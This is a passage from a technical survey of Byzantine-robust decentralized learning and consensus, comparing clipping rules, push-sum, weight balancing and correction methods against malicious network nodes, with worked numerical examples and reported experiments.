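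The condition for ClippedGossip gets stricter as the spectral gap γ shrinks. A ring of 100 honest nodes has a γ of about 0.001, so the extra factor of γ alone makes the condition about a thousand times stricter. CS+ would not have a guarantee on that ring either, because with a weight of 1 on every link, μ_2 is about 0.004, far too small for even one malicious neighbour.

The differences in the table reflect the proofs as well as the rules. When Gaucher and colleagues analyse ClippedGossip with their own framework, the condition becomes 8b < μ_2, which allows 12 malicious neighbours in the fully linked network and one in the network of two groups. This condition no longer includes the factor γ, but nodes still need to know who is honest to set the radius.

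The full theorem for IOS is even stricter than the table suggests, because the bound on ρ contains a factor of 12. It guarantees that training on a fully connected network tolerates one malicious node only if there are more than 9,200 honest nodes. However, in Wu and colleagues' experiments on random networks with 20 honest nodes, IOS worked well with up to six malicious ones. A rule may still work when its condition fails, but nobody has proved a guarantee for that case.

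### A penalty that ignores distance

An older method needs neither weights nor degrees. Peng, Li and Ling (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Stochastic Optimization over Static and Time-Varying Networks*, add a penalty to the training objective for every difference between neighbouring models. The penalty is λ times the sum of the absolute differences between their parameters. Each node then updates its model with

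x_i(new) = x_i − η (g_i + λ Σ_j sign(x_i − x_j))

where η is the training step and the sign function acts on each parameter separately. It is 1 for a positive difference and −1 for a negative one. Each neighbour therefore pulls each parameter towards its own value by ηλ, whether the difference is 0.1 or 1,000.

Two honest neighbours pull each other equally hard in opposite directions, provided they treat ties symmetrically, so their pulls cancel without a mixing matrix. Neither node can wrongly discard the other. Only malicious neighbours and the nodes' own gradients can move the honest average. The method also works when links appear and disappear, because nodes have no weights to update. Peng and colleagues require only that links recurring often enough connect all the honest nodes.

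However, λ is hard to choose, because a penalty strong enough to bring honest nodes together also gives malicious ones more influence. Suppose two linked nodes have the quadratic error from earlier, with best models at 0 and 10. With λ = 2, the penalty is too weak to bring them together, and they stop at 2 and 8. They agree on 5 only if λ is at least 5. But if each also has a malicious neighbour that always reports a huge value, then with λ = 5 both nodes end at 10.

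Unlike under the three rules above, the malicious nodes' pull also doesn't weaken when the honest nodes agree. Peng et al. prove that training reaches a region around the correct model if the errors are strongly convex. The region's size depends on the number of malicious nodes and the shape of the network. He et al. object that the guaranteed speed is worse than that of a node training alone. A follow-up, *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Stochastic Gradient Noise-Independent Learning Error* (2023), applies the same update, under the name DRSA, to nodes that each have a fixed set of training examples.

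### An attack on the weakest part of the network

The spectral heterogeneity attack pushes honest nodes apart where their network is easiest to split. Averaging shrinks disagreement across this split more slowly than any other disagreement. Its pattern is the Fiedler vector, the eigenvector of the honest Laplacian that belongs to μ_2.

If e is the Fiedler vector, scaled to length 1, malicious neighbours send node i the message

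y_i = x_i + ε_i e_i Σ_j e_j x_j

The sum measures how much of the slow pattern the honest models already contain, e_i indicates which side of the split node i is on, and ε_i is the strength of the attack.

In the network of two groups of 13, the entries of e are equal within each group and have opposite signs in the two groups. Each node in the first group therefore receives its own model plus ε_i times half the difference between the group averages, and each node in the second group receives its own model minus the same amount. These messages push each node away from the other group. For example, if the averages are 5 and −5 and ε_i is 1, a node that holds 5 receives 10 and a node that holds −5 receives −10.

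In 2025, Gaucher and colleagues tested this attack on that network. The 26 honest nodes trained a small image classifier on MNIST, using different mixes of digits, and the number of malicious neighbours per honest node varied from 1 to 11. The defences were CS+, ClippedGossip with its practical radius, IOS, and a rule that drops the most distant neighbours. All four used momentum, a running average of recent gradients that reduces noise.

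The attacker searched for the attack strength that would maximise the error of each honest node's rule. This search matters most against rules that drop messages, because they discard the malicious messages in a crude attack and the defence then looks perfect.

Only CS+ remained highly resilient. After 300 training steps, the new attack had disrupted the other three defences more than either the dissensus attack or "A Little Is Enough", which shifts messages by a small multiple of the spread between honest models. Gaucher and colleagues conclude that their theory ranks the methods correctly and that some of them fail before the general limit. Each training result comes from a single random seed on an easy task, so small differences between the rules mean little.

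The same network shows why b should not be set too high. Suppose all nodes in one group hold 5, all nodes in the other hold −5, and no node is malicious. Each node has 12 neighbours at distance 0 and eight at distance 10. With b = 4, CS+ counts eight neighbours, starting from the farthest, and sets the radius to 10, so the groups move towards each other normally. With b = 5, it counts ten, and the last two are in the node's own group, so the radius is zero and no node ever moves. If the models within each group differed slightly, the radius would be about as large as those differences, and the groups would approach each other slowly.

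Gaucher and colleagues (2024) note that a clipping rule stays safe if nodes overestimate the number of malicious neighbours, as long as the network is connected well enough to tolerate the higher number. The overestimate still reduces performance when nobody attacks.

### Earlier tests

The experiments from 2022 and 2023 predate CS+ and the new attack, so they compared only older rules. He et al. used two groups of ten honest nodes joined by a single link, with images of the digits 0 to 4 in one group and 5 to 9 in the other. With no attacker, the trimmed mean and two other robust rules reached only about 50% accuracy, because they discarded everything that came across the link. ClippedGossip did about as well as plain averaging.

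Wu and colleagues later compared ClippedGossip, which they called by its older name, self-centred clipping, with IOS and the sign-based penalty. The table gives their results for the two-group experiment described earlier, in which each of the ten honest nodes had images of one digit.

| What the malicious nodes send | Sign-based penalty | ClippedGossip | IOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing harmful (no attack) | 81.55% | 91.73% | 91.73% |
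| Random noise around the honest neighbours' average | 89.24% | 91.55% | 91.68% |
| The honest neighbours' average with its sign reversed | 11.35% | 48.99% | 91.66% |
| Messages that isolate each neighbour | 78.87% | 86.12% | 91.64% |
| A copy of a random honest neighbour's model | 86.06% | 91.65% | 88.84% |
| Values slightly off the honest average | 61.37% | 91.11% | 82.78% |

ClippedGossip used a fixed radius of 0.3. Under the reversed-sign and small-shift attacks, it is exactly as accurate as plain averaging, which suggests that the radius was too large to shorten the differences between models much. IOS withstands the reversed-sign attack but loses about 9 percentage points of accuracy under the small-shift attack, which hardly affects plain averaging. IOS probably drops models from honest participants with unusual data and keeps those from malicious participants, as in the example with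 the hidden 5.

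## Accepting uneven weights and correcting for them

Nodes can average with uneven weights, estimate how uneven they are and correct for it, instead of imitating a doubly stochastic matrix. This is useful when links run only one way, or when a node has stopped listening to a neighbour that still listens to it.

### Why one-way links are hard to balance

With one-way links, a node can count the messages it receives but may not know how many nodes use its own, because receivers cannot directly tell it that they are listening or have stopped. It can therefore make the weights in its row sum to one, but not those in its column, as Liang, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Achieving Linear Speedup and Near-Optimal Complexity for Decentralized Optimization over Row-stochastic Networks*.

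In the filtering example, three honest nodes are all linked to each other. If node 1 permanently ignores node 2 and every node takes the plain mean of the values it still uses, node 1 averages its own value with node 3's, while nodes 2 and 3 average all three values. Each row of the weight matrix sums to one, but the stationary weights of nodes 1, 2 and 3 are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4.

Doubly stochastic weights exist for this network, but the nodes have to search for them together. Charalambous and Hadjicostis (2012), in *Distributed Formation of Balanced and Bistochastic Weighted Diagraphs in Multi-Agent Systems*, let each sender set one weight, w_j, for all its outgoing links. Every weight starts at 1, and in each round node j computes

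w_j(new) = w_j + β_j (S_j/D_j − w_j)

Here S_j is the total weight on its incoming links, D_j is the number of nodes that receive its messages, and β_j is a step size between 0 and 1. A node that receives more weight than it sends raises its outgoing weights, and a node that sends more lowers them. With β_j = 1/2, the example develops as follows:

| Round | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
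| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 1.63 | 1.06 |
| Limit | 0.56 | 1.67 | 1.11 |

The limits have the ratio 1 : 3 : 2. If the nodes scale them to 1/5, 3/5 and 2/5 and keep the remaining weight for their own values, the matrix is doubly stochastic:

| | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node 1 | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 |
| Node 2 | 1/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| Node 3 | 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/5 |

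The weights on the nodes' own values are essential on some networks, which have no doubly stochastic weights without them.

This procedure requires much more of the nodes than the Metropolis rule. Every node must know how many others receive its messages, announce its weight in each round and keep adjusting it until the whole network settles. In a four-node example from Charalambous and Hadjicostis, the imbalance shrank by about 40% per round with β_j = 0.5, but by only 11% with 0.1 and 22% with 0.9. Their second algorithm also adjusts the self-weights and keeps every column sum at one, so nodes can start averaging before the rows are balanced. Other methods reach exact balance in a finite number of steps, according to the review in *Distributed Weight Balancing in Directed Topologies* (2018).

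Excluding a malicious participant can also unbalance these weights, because they balance only each node's totals, whereas symmetric weights balance each link separately. If node 2 is malicious and node 3 takes back the 3/5 it gave to node 2, the shares of nodes 1 and 3 become 1/3 and 2/3, and the remaining nodes would have to balance their weights again.

### Push-sum

Push-sum needs only columns that sum to one. Each node holds two numbers, y_i, which starts at its own value, and a companion number z_i, which starts at 1. In every round it splits both into equal parts, keeps one part and sends one to each receiver. In the notation used here, the equations in Yuan and Ishii (2024), *Resilient Average Consensus with Adversaries via Distributed Detection and Recovery*, are

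y_i(new) = Σ_j y_j/(D_j + 1)

z_i(new) = Σ_j z_j/(D_j + 1)

where the sums run over node i and the nodes that send to it. Node i's estimate of the average is y_i/z_i.

Suppose node 2 starts at 12 and the others at 0, and node 2 knows that only node 3 receives its messages. In the first round, node 2 splits (12, 1) into two parts of (6, 1/2). Nodes 1 and 3 each split (0, 1) into three parts of (0, 1/3). Node 1 keeps one part and receives one from node 3, which gives it (0, 2/3). Nodes 2 and 3 each end up with (6, 7/6).

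| Round | Node 1: y, z, ratio | Nodes 2 and 3: y, z, ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0.67, 0 | 6, 1.17, 5.14 |
| 2 | 2, 0.61, 3.27 | 5, 1.19, 4.19 |
| 3 | 2.33, 0.60, 3.88 | 4.83, 1.20, 4.03 |

The ratios approach the correct average, 4. Splitting the values doesn't change their totals, which stay at 12 for y and 3 for z. Over many rounds, each node comes to hold the same fixed fraction of both totals. This fraction differs from node to node, but it cancels in the ratio, which leaves 12/3.

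*Dynamic Approaches to In-Network Aggregation* (2008) calls the pair of numbers a node's mass and warns that a departing node takes its mass with it. Lost messages also remove mass. *Push sum with transmission failures* (2015) proves that the nodes still agree when messages are lost, but generally not on the correct value. A link that only one side has cut causes the same error. If node 1 has cut its link with node 2 but node 2 hasn't, node 2 keeps sending a third of its mass to node 1, which discards it. The three nodes then agree on about 2.83 instead of 4.

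Running totals solve the problem of lost messages. Each node sends the sum of everything it has sent on a link so far, and the receiver subtracts the last total it received. The next message that arrives then makes up for any that went missing.

*Stability and Generalization of Push-Sum Based Decentralized Optimization over Directed Graphs* (2026) describes Stochastic Gradient Push, which adapts push-sum to training by combining it with stochastic gradients and keeps the usual convergence rate. Both methods assume that senders split their mass honestly.

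### Lies about the companion number

*On the Convergence Rate of Average Consensus and Distributed Optimization* (2016) points out that push-sum relies on the z values continuing to sum to the number of nodes. No node sees this total. In the first round of the example, node 2 should send node 3 the pair (6, 1/2). The table shows what happens if node 2 sends something else once and then follows the protocol.

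| Node 2 sends | Total y | Total z | Agreed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 1/2), the correct pair | 12 | 3 | 4 |
| (6, 2), which creates weight | 12 | 4.5 | 2.67 |
| (6, 0), which destroys weight | 12 | 2.5 | 4.8 |
| (60, 5), which inflates both numbers | 66 | 7.5 | 8.8 |

If node 2 sends a companion number of zero in every round, the total weight shrinks towards zero while the total value stays at 12, so all the ratios grow without limit.

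The inflated pair is the hardest to detect. Its ratio is 12, node 2's true starting value, so a filter that compares ratios does not flag it, even though node 2's share of the result rises from a third to 73%. The false report works like the exaggerated importance that Kailkhura and colleagues study, except that node 2 can repeat it in any round.

Node 3 cannot check the companion number from the message alone. Honest values of z vary widely between nodes, and node 2's correct value depends on what it received from node 1, which node 3 did not see. A fixed upper limit on z would catch only grossly inflated values, because a node that receives from many others can legitimately hold a lot of weight.

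### What resilient versions assume

Yuan and Ishii make push-sum resilient with running totals, which let a node undo everything a malicious neighbour has contributed once it has identified that neighbour. Nodes must forward what they have received so that others can recompute their results and identify malicious nodes. The method also assumes that a malicious node sends the same message to all its neighbours, that honest nodes know the network up to two links away, and that there are enough separate routes for majority votes. *Trustworthy Distributed Average Consensus based on Locally Assessed Trust Evaluations* (2023) instead relies on trust assessments that must eventually identify every malicious neighbour, whether that neighbour sends messages or receives them.

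For training, *Fast Distributed Optimization over Directed Graphs under Malicious Attacks using Trust* (Dayı, Akgün and colleagues, 2024) protects a related method called push-pull from malicious nodes. Push-pull mixes models with a row-stochastic matrix and gradient estimates with a column-stochastic one, as *On the Linear Speedup of the Push-Pull Method for Decentralized Optimization* (2025) explains. The gradient estimates must always add up to the sum of the nodes' current gradients.

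Tampering can break this condition permanently. Suppose a malicious node adds 5 to the sum of three honest nodes' estimates, and the honest nodes then exclude it. With the quadratic errors from earlier, the honest nodes stop where their gradients sum to −5 instead of zero, so their model is 5/3 below the correct one. Restarting would remove the error, but the nodes cannot detect whether any attackers remain.

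Dayı and colleagues therefore let each node keep a running sum of gradients, s_i, and use its latest change as the gradient estimate. With C for the column-stochastic matrix, the update is

s_i(new) = Σ_j C_ij s_j + ∇f_i

Because the columns of C sum to one, the total of all s_i rises by exactly Σ_i ∇f_i in each round, whatever its previous value was. Once the malicious nodes are gone, past tampering no longer affects the estimate. Until then, the algorithm confines each s_i to a region that grows over time.

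The guarantee sets no limit on the number of malicious nodes, but it depends on information from outside the messages. Robots might use cameras or the physical characteristics of a radio signal to judge whether a neighbour is genuine. These observations may be noisy, but they must favour honest nodes on average. Computers that train a model over the internet have no obvious equivalent of the cameras. The theory also requires strongly convex errors, directed paths between all honest nodes, and at least one honest observer for every malicious node.

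### Estimating each node's share

The row-stochastic alternative does not require a node to know who receives its messages. Each node estimates its own stationary weight and divides its gradient by that estimate, so nodes with smaller stationary weights take larger steps.

To do this, node i keeps a list of n numbers, one for each node in the network. Its entry for node k is v_ik. At the start, v_ii is 1 and the other entries are 0. The nodes average their lists with the same weights as their models:

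v_ik(new) = Σ_j W_ij v_jk

x_i(new) = Σ_j W_ij x_j − η g_i/v_ii(new)

After t rounds, the lists are the rows of W^t, which all approach the stationary weights p_1, ..., p_n. Node i's entry for itself therefore approaches p_i. In the three-node example, these entries are 0.5, 0.33 and 0.33 after one round and 0.42, 0.22 and 0.39 after two. They approach 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, so node 2 eventually takes steps twice as large as the others for the same gradient.

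To see why the bias cancels, multiply the model update by p_i and add up over all nodes. Since p^T W = p^T, this gives

Σ_i p_i x_i(new) = Σ_i p_i x_i − η Σ_i (p_i/v_ii) g_i

Once v_ii is close to p_i, the fraction is close to one and every gradient counts equally. The weights remain uneven, but the training objective is now the average error. The step is n times the average gradient, so η must be correspondingly smaller.

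The lists add little communication if the model has millions of parameters. Dividing by a node's share is a bigger problem, since a node takes a very large step if its share, or its early estimate of that share, is tiny. Liang and colleagues make the method more stable by averaging several times between gradient steps.

They also prove a lower bound on the error. Up to constants, no algorithm of this kind can guarantee a squared gradient below

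σ/√(nK) + (1 + ln κ)/(γK)

after K rounds in the worst case. Here σ measures the gradient noise, γ is a version of the spectral gap for uneven weights, and κ is the largest share divided by the smallest. The unevenness appears only as a logarithm and only in the second term, which fades faster. But ln κ can grow in proportion to the number of nodes on some directed networks, so the logarithm is not always small.

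### Removing suspects and then rescaling

Zhang and colleagues combine this correction with a test for malicious neighbours. Their method, DRSGD-ByMI, begins on a network with two-way links and runs in three phases.

1. The nodes train for a while with an existing robust rule, such as IOS, until their models are similar.
2. Each node tests its neighbours and removes the incoming links from those it suspects.
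3. The nodes scale their remaining weights to sum to one and train with the two update equations above, without a robust rule.

For the test, every node sets aside some data, splits it in half and computes a gradient on each half. It sends both gradients, g_j' and g_j'', to its neighbours. Node i forms a robust average m_i of the first gradients it receives and gives each neighbour the score

S_ij = (g_j' − m_i)^T Ω_i (g_j'' − m_i)

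where Ω_i is a matrix that rescales the differences or picks out the most informative directions. For an honest neighbour, both differences are mostly independent noise, so the score is about equally likely to be positive or negative. If a malicious neighbour's data shift both gradients in the same direction, its score is large and positive.

Node i can therefore use the negative scores to estimate how many honest neighbours have large positive scores by chance. It picks the smallest threshold r at which the number of scores below −r is at most α times the number above r. Suppose seven honest neighbours score −3, −2, −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2, and three malicious ones score 9, 12 and 15. With α = 0.2, the threshold is 3 and the node removes exactly the three malicious neighbours.

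The theory gives three guarantees, each with high probability:

- An honest node finds all its malicious neighbours if their gradients differ enough from honest ones and the test has enough data or enough malicious neighbours to compare.
- If a node has many malicious neighbours, honest ones make up at most about a fraction α of those it removes. If it has few, it wrongly removes at most 2(ln m)³ neighbours, where m is the number of nodes.
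- If the honest nodes still have directed paths to one another and no incoming links from malicious nodes, the average squared gradient over K rounds is of order 1/√(m_g K), where m_g is the number of honest nodes. This matches the best rate without malicious nodes.

The last bound falls to zero with more training, unlike the bounds for robust rules. But the bound on wrongly removed neighbours is useful only for large networks. For the 150 nodes in the experiments, 2(ln m)³ is about 250, more than the total number of nodes. The theorem that honest nodes stay connected begins to apply at roughly 5,000 nodes when each pair of nodes is linked with probability 0.5, as in those experiments.

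The method nevertheless worked well in most tests. Zhang and colleagues trained a small image classifier on MNIST with 20% malicious nodes, initial Metropolis weights and α = 0.2. UBAR and BALANCE are other robust rules that select neighbours by how similar or useful their models are. Each cell gives the accuracy with the robust rule alone, averaged over honest nodes, then the accuracy of DRSGD-ByMI with the same rule as its warm-up.

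| Attack | UBAR | IOS | BALANCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data replaced mostly by noise | 93.3% → 97.2% | 95.2% → 97.4% | 86.5% → 97.1% |
| Random gradients | 93.3% → 97.4% | 76.3% → 96.9% | 97.3% → 97.3% |
| Honest average gradient with its sign reversed | 93.0% → 97.6% | 10.9% → 97.4% | 97.2% → 97.3% |

In all nine cases, every honest node found all its malicious neighbours. Between 4% and 40% of the neighbours that nodes removed were honest, although the target was 20%. DRSGD-ByMI's gain over BALANCE was negligible in two of the three attacks. On the harder Fashion-MNIST images of clothing, the gain was 0.3 to 1.1 percentage points.

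### When the test fails

The theory assumes that all honest nodes draw their data from the same distribution, and the image experiments gave every node the same mix of labels. If one honest node had only images of sevens, both its gradients would differ from the average in the same direction, like a malicious node's. Its neighbours would probably remove it. If every neighbour did, its share would fall to zero, and rescaling could not bring its data back. Zhang and colleagues leave the case of differing data to future research.

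This assumption also makes the correction less important, because uneven shares cause little bias when the nodes have similar data. The experiments do not compare training with and without rescaling, so most of the improvement may come from removing the malicious nodes.

An attacker can also exploit the test. The theory assumes that both gradients of a malicious node come from one distribution, but the node can send anything, so it can shift them in opposite directions. Its score is then large and negative, which lets it escape removal and raises the threshold for the others. In the example, if the malicious neighbour with a score of 12 gets −12 instead, the threshold rises from 3 to 12, and the node removes only the neighbour that scores 15. A malicious node could also behave well until the test is over, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether repeated tests would catch it.

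Missing even one malicious neighbour can greatly reduce accuracy, because the last phase has no other protection. With 10% malicious nodes and reversed gradients on MNIST, 99.9% of honest nodes found all their malicious neighbours after a warm-up with IOS, yet accuracy was only 78.8%. With 135 honest nodes and five runs, that detection rate corresponds to about one node failing in one run. If that run ended at 10% accuracy and the others at about 97%, the average would be about 80%, close to the reported figure. Misses did less harm on Fashion-MNIST with noisy data, where accuracy stayed at 83.7% with a detection rate of 99.1%.

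An undetected malicious neighbour can corrupt the correction as well as the model. Suppose the centre of the four-node star fails to detect malicious leaf 4, which always sends a list with 1 for itself and 0 for every other node. The honest nodes' lists gradually approach this one, so their entries for themselves approach zero. With Metropolis weights, the centre's entry for itself is about 0.0002 after 100 rounds instead of about a third. The centre divides its gradient by this entry, so its step is about 1,600 times too large.

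The leaf could also put the 1 in the centre's place. The centre would then divide its gradient by a number close to one, while the other honest nodes would divide theirs by numbers close to zero. Both false lists would pass a check that the entries are non-negative and sum to one.

### Whether the correction is worth its extra messages

Wu and colleagues object that push-sum and push-pull need additional messages, which make it harder to defend against malicious nodes. The amount of extra data is a minor concern, since push-sum adds one number and the row-stochastic method adds n. The greater concern is that a false companion number or list changes the scale of honest contributions. Clipping limits how far a false model can move a neighbour, but the rules for robust averaging were not designed to limit this change of scale, and their guarantees do not cover it.

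The objection is weaker on networks with one-way links, where symmetric weights are impossible. Weight balancing removes the need for an ongoing correction, but it also relies on messages from every node. In practice, the choice is therefore between kinds of extra information, all of which need protection.

On two-way links, nodes can often avoid the correction. DRSGD-ByMI makes the weights uneven by cutting links on one side only. If the node cutting a link notified its neighbour, both could drop the link and add its weight to the weight they give their own values, which would leave the weights among honest nodes doubly stochastic. If each channel is authenticated, a malicious node could misuse such a notice only to cut its own links. However, every wrongly removed link would be lost in both directions, so the honest network needs enough spare links to stay connected.

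## Checking neighbours' updates and restoring the exact average

When nodes have agreed on their weights, a neighbour that knows node i's weights and the values node i has received can compute node i's next value, compare it with the value node i reports, and undo any difference. If the nodes are averaging fixed starting values, this can restore the exact average of the honest nodes' values, which robust averaging rules only approximate.

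To check node i's update under Metropolis weights, a neighbour needs the current values and degrees of node i and all of node i's neighbours. Suppose the centre and leaf 2 of the four-node star start at 0, leaf 3 starts at 48, and malicious leaf 4 always sends 80. The average of the honest nodes' values is 16. Leaf 4 receives only the centre's 0, so it should move to 3/4 · 80 + 1/4 · 0 = 60. When it sends 80 again, the centre can tell that the value is 20 too high. The check uses the degrees that nodes report, so a false degree also distorts the expected value.

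The centre is harder to check, because leaf 2 knows the values of leaves 3 and 4 only from what the centre passes on. Each leaf can confirm that the centre has copied that leaf's value correctly, but these checks are enough only if the centre has to send everyone the same list. Otherwise it could send each leaf a list with that leaf's true value and false values for the others. Methods of this kind therefore usually assume that nodes broadcast, as they would by radio, so that all neighbours receive the same message.

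### Subtracting the error

Zheng, He and colleagues (2022), in *Resilient Average Consensus*, build a method on these checks. In each round, node i broadcasts its new value, any correction it has made, and copies of the values it received in the previous round. Its neighbour j then does two things:

1. It compares the copy of its own value with the value it sent. If the copy is wrong, j multiplies the difference by W_ij and subtracts the result from its own value.
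2. It recomputes node i's average from the copies. If node i reported something else, all of i's neighbours see the same error, and each subtracts an equal share of it.

In the example, the centre is leaf 4's only neighbour, so it subtracts the whole 20. The four values then add up to 128, as they did at the start.

Honest nodes can also miscalculate, so if an error is below a limit that shrinks every round, neighbours correct it without cutting the node off. If the error exceeds the limit, they cut node i off and add the difference between its last value and its starting value to their own values, again in equal shares. This removes node i's starting value from the total. For leaf 4 the difference is 80 − 80 = 0, and the correction of 20 has already returned the honest total from 68 to 48.

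Zheng and colleagues prove that all nodes that remain in the network, including any misbehaving node whose errors stayed below the limit, converge to the exact average of their starting values. The theorem requires the remaining network to be connected and no two misbehaving nodes to be neighbours. It also requires all honest neighbours to cut a node off together, although only the neighbour whose value is misstated can detect a falsified copy. Zheng and colleagues suggest that mobile nodes could help with this. A malicious node could also disguise its errors as corrections, so they assume that it either cannot falsely signal that it has detected misbehaviour or does not know how quickly corrections may change.

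The copies make messages much longer. A node with 20 neighbours sends 21 values per round instead of one.

In a simulation with ten nodes, one malicious node kept adding an oscillating error and one faulty node added an error that faded. The other nodes isolated the malicious node at step 24, kept the faulty one and reached the exact average. A second version of the method handles unreliable links by estimating the errors a node has missed from those it has seen. In theory, it reaches the correct average in expectation. Over 1,000 runs, its mean result was 1.133, compared with a correct average of 1.152, while a filter that discards extreme values averaged 1.084. The reported variance of 0.0166 means a single run typically missed by about 0.13. If that variance describes the 1,000 runs, chance is unlikely to explain the 0.019 gap in the mean, so the method may have a small bias in practice.

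### Reversing a distrusted neighbour's influence

In *Trustworthy Distributed Average Consensus based on Locally Assessed Trust Evaluations*, Hadjicostis and Domínguez-García separate detecting malicious nodes from repairing the average. Each node evaluates whether each neighbour is trustworthy, and these evaluations may be wrong at first and may change. The algorithm prevents earlier mistakes from having a lasting effect on the result.

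All links have weight 1/N, where N is the number of nodes or an upper bound on it. On the four-node star, this gives the same weights as the Metropolis rule. Each node broadcasts R_i, the running total of all the values it has held in previous rounds and the current one. When node i stops trusting neighbour m, it ignores new messages from m, keeps that link's weight for its own value, and adds a correction to its value:

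(R_i − R_m)/N

The totals R_m and R_i cover the rounds in which the two nodes have already exchanged values. Subtracting R_m/N removes everything node i has received from m, and adding R_i/N restores everything node i has sent to m. If node i later decides that m is honest, it makes the opposite correction with the current totals.

Suppose the centre of the star trusts leaf 4 for two rounds before detecting the problem. By then, leaf 4 has sent 80 + 80 = 160 and the centre has sent 0 + 32 = 32. The correction is (32 − 160)/4 = −32, which the centre adds in round 3.

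| Round | Centre | Leaf 2 | Leaf 3 | Honest average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 48 | 16 |
| 1 | 32 | 0 | 36 | 22.7 |
| 2 | 37 | 8 | 35 | 26.7 |
| 3, with the correction | −2.75 | 15.25 | 35.5 | 16 |
| 4 | 11.3 | 10.8 | 25.9 | 16 |
| 10 | 16.0 | 14.6 | 17.4 | 16 |

If the centre had cut the link and done nothing else, the honest nodes would have agreed on 26.7. By round 3, leaves 2 and 3 have also absorbed some of the malicious value through the centre, but they don't need to correct anything. Averaging between honest nodes with matching weights leaves their total unchanged, so all of the excess entered through the link between the centre and leaf 4. The centre can therefore remove all of it, and further averaging spreads the correction.

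Hadjicostis and Domínguez-García prove that the honest nodes converge to the exact average of their starting values if they form a connected network and eventually classify all their neighbours correctly as honest or malicious. Each node stores only one extra number per neighbour. In a simulation with five nodes, one of them malicious, the malicious node added random errors and the honest nodes classified their neighbours at random for the first 20 rounds. The honest nodes reached the correct average after about 30 rounds. With 20 nodes, three of them malicious, this took about 60 rounds. Both simulations gave the nodes the correct classifications after round 20, so they don't test whether the nodes can detect malicious neighbours themselves, only whether they can restore the average afterwards.

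Running totals also help with detection, because they allow neighbours to check past behaviour. If node i has followed the protocol, its value after any number of rounds is

x_i = x_i(0) + (1/N) Σ_j (R_j − R_i)

where the sum runs over the neighbours it trusts. After two rounds, leaf 4 should therefore hold 80 + (32 − 160)/4 = 48, but it reports 80. A neighbour can make this check at random times and still catch earlier misbehaviour, unless the malicious node has already undone its effect on the average. For the check, the neighbour needs running totals from nodes two links away, which might have to transmit at higher power to reach it.

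A malicious node can also falsely accuse an honest neighbour. The neighbour then stops trusting the accuser, and their link disappears. This slows the averaging but doesn't change the result as long as the honest nodes remain connected.

### When malicious neighbours cover for each other

Two neighbouring malicious nodes can defeat these checks. Hadjicostis and Domínguez-García give the example of six nodes in a line, where nodes 5 and 6 are malicious. Node 5 changes its value at will, and node 6 reports whatever inputs would justify the change. Node 4 finds that node 5's calculation fits those inputs. Node 6's only neighbour is node 5, so it has no honest neighbour to expose it.

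Yuan and Ishii solve this problem by requiring more links. Suppose each honest node receives messages from at most f malicious ones. Every node must then receive messages from each node two links away, either directly or through at least 2f + 1 intermediate nodes, so that most of the copies it receives are correct. Unless the network is fully linked, each node therefore needs at least 2f + 1 incoming links.

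In a fully linked network, every node receives every value directly, and the method tolerates up to n − 2 malicious nodes out of n, far above the limit of one third for robust gossip. The proof of that limit relies on malicious nodes sending different messages to different honest groups, which broadcasting prevents. Yuan and Ishii also aim for a weaker result, because their average includes malicious nodes that invent a starting value and then follow the protocol, and no algorithm can detect this. They suggest rejecting starting values outside a fixed range, which limits the harm but may exclude honest nodes.

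*Multi-Agent Trustworthy Consensus under Random Dynamic Attacks* (2025) objects that methods using information from two links away need better-connected honest nodes and a limit on the number of malicious ones. It also criticises one such algorithm for assuming that nobody misbehaves during initialisation.

### One average for every possible set of culprits

Nodes can also look for malicious participants by comparing the results of several averages. Ramos, Silvestre and colleagues (2025), in *Average consensus with resilience and privacy guarantees without losing accuracy*, assume that at most f of the n nodes are faulty. For every possible set of up to f nodes, the network runs a separate average that leaves that set out. Each average has its own doubly stochastic matrix with the fixed weight 1/(d_max + 1), where d_max is the largest degree in the remaining network.

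The paper's example has five nodes and f = 1, so there are six averages: one over the whole network and five that each leave out one node. Nodes 2 to 5 start at 0.4, 0.65, 0.1 and 0.8. Node 1 is faulty, and its messages settle at 0, eventually pulling every average that includes it to 0. The average without node 1 approaches 0.4875, the correct result, and the honest nodes choose it because it differs from all the others. If no node were faulty, all five smaller averages would differ from the full one, so the nodes would keep the full average.

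The theorem states that the honest nodes reach their exact average under four conditions:

- The honest nodes form a connected network.
- There are at most f faulty nodes.
- Each faulty node's messages settle at a constant value.
- No two different choices of up to f honest nodes to leave out give the same average of starting values.

The third condition rules out an easy attack. Without it, a malicious node in the five-node example could send a different constant in each of the six averages. All the smaller averages would then differ from the full one, which the nodes would take to mean that nobody is faulty. They would keep the full average, whose value the attacker has chosen.

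The proof also has a gap when several faulty nodes settle at different values. It assumes that the mixture of faulty values is the same whichever honest node is left out, but this depends on the network. Suppose honest nodes w, u, v and z form a line in that order. Faulty node A sends 0 to w and u, and faulty node B sends 1 to v and z. Node u settles at 0.375 if the average leaves out w, and at 0.25 if it leaves out z. A node that looks for a result unlike all the others could choose one of these by mistake. In a simulation with ten nodes, three of which settled at different values, the honest nodes still reached the correct average.

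That simulation needed 176 averages. With 100 nodes and f = 3 there would be 166,751, and in training each would need its own copy of the model. Ramos and colleagues bound a node's computation per round by a multiple of the larger of f n^(2f) and its number of neighbours. This bound, which they call polynomial, is polynomial in n only when f is fixed.

Nodes can keep their starting values private by adding random noise to their values in the first few rounds and then subtracting the total noise they added. Because the columns of every matrix sum to one, this doesn't change the final averages. A curious neighbour cannot work out a node's exact starting value if that node has another neighbour that the curious one cannot observe. Checking each update would remove this privacy, since neighbours would have to see all of the node's inputs.

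### Why private gradients escape the check

All these methods average starting values that stay fixed. In training, a node also takes a gradient step in every round, using data that its neighbours cannot see. The neighbours may be able to recompute the averaged model x_i, but the node then sends x_i − ηg_i, and only the node knows g_i. Any message is consistent with some gradient, so with η = 0.1, leaf 4 can justify sending 80 instead of 60 by claiming that its gradient was −200.

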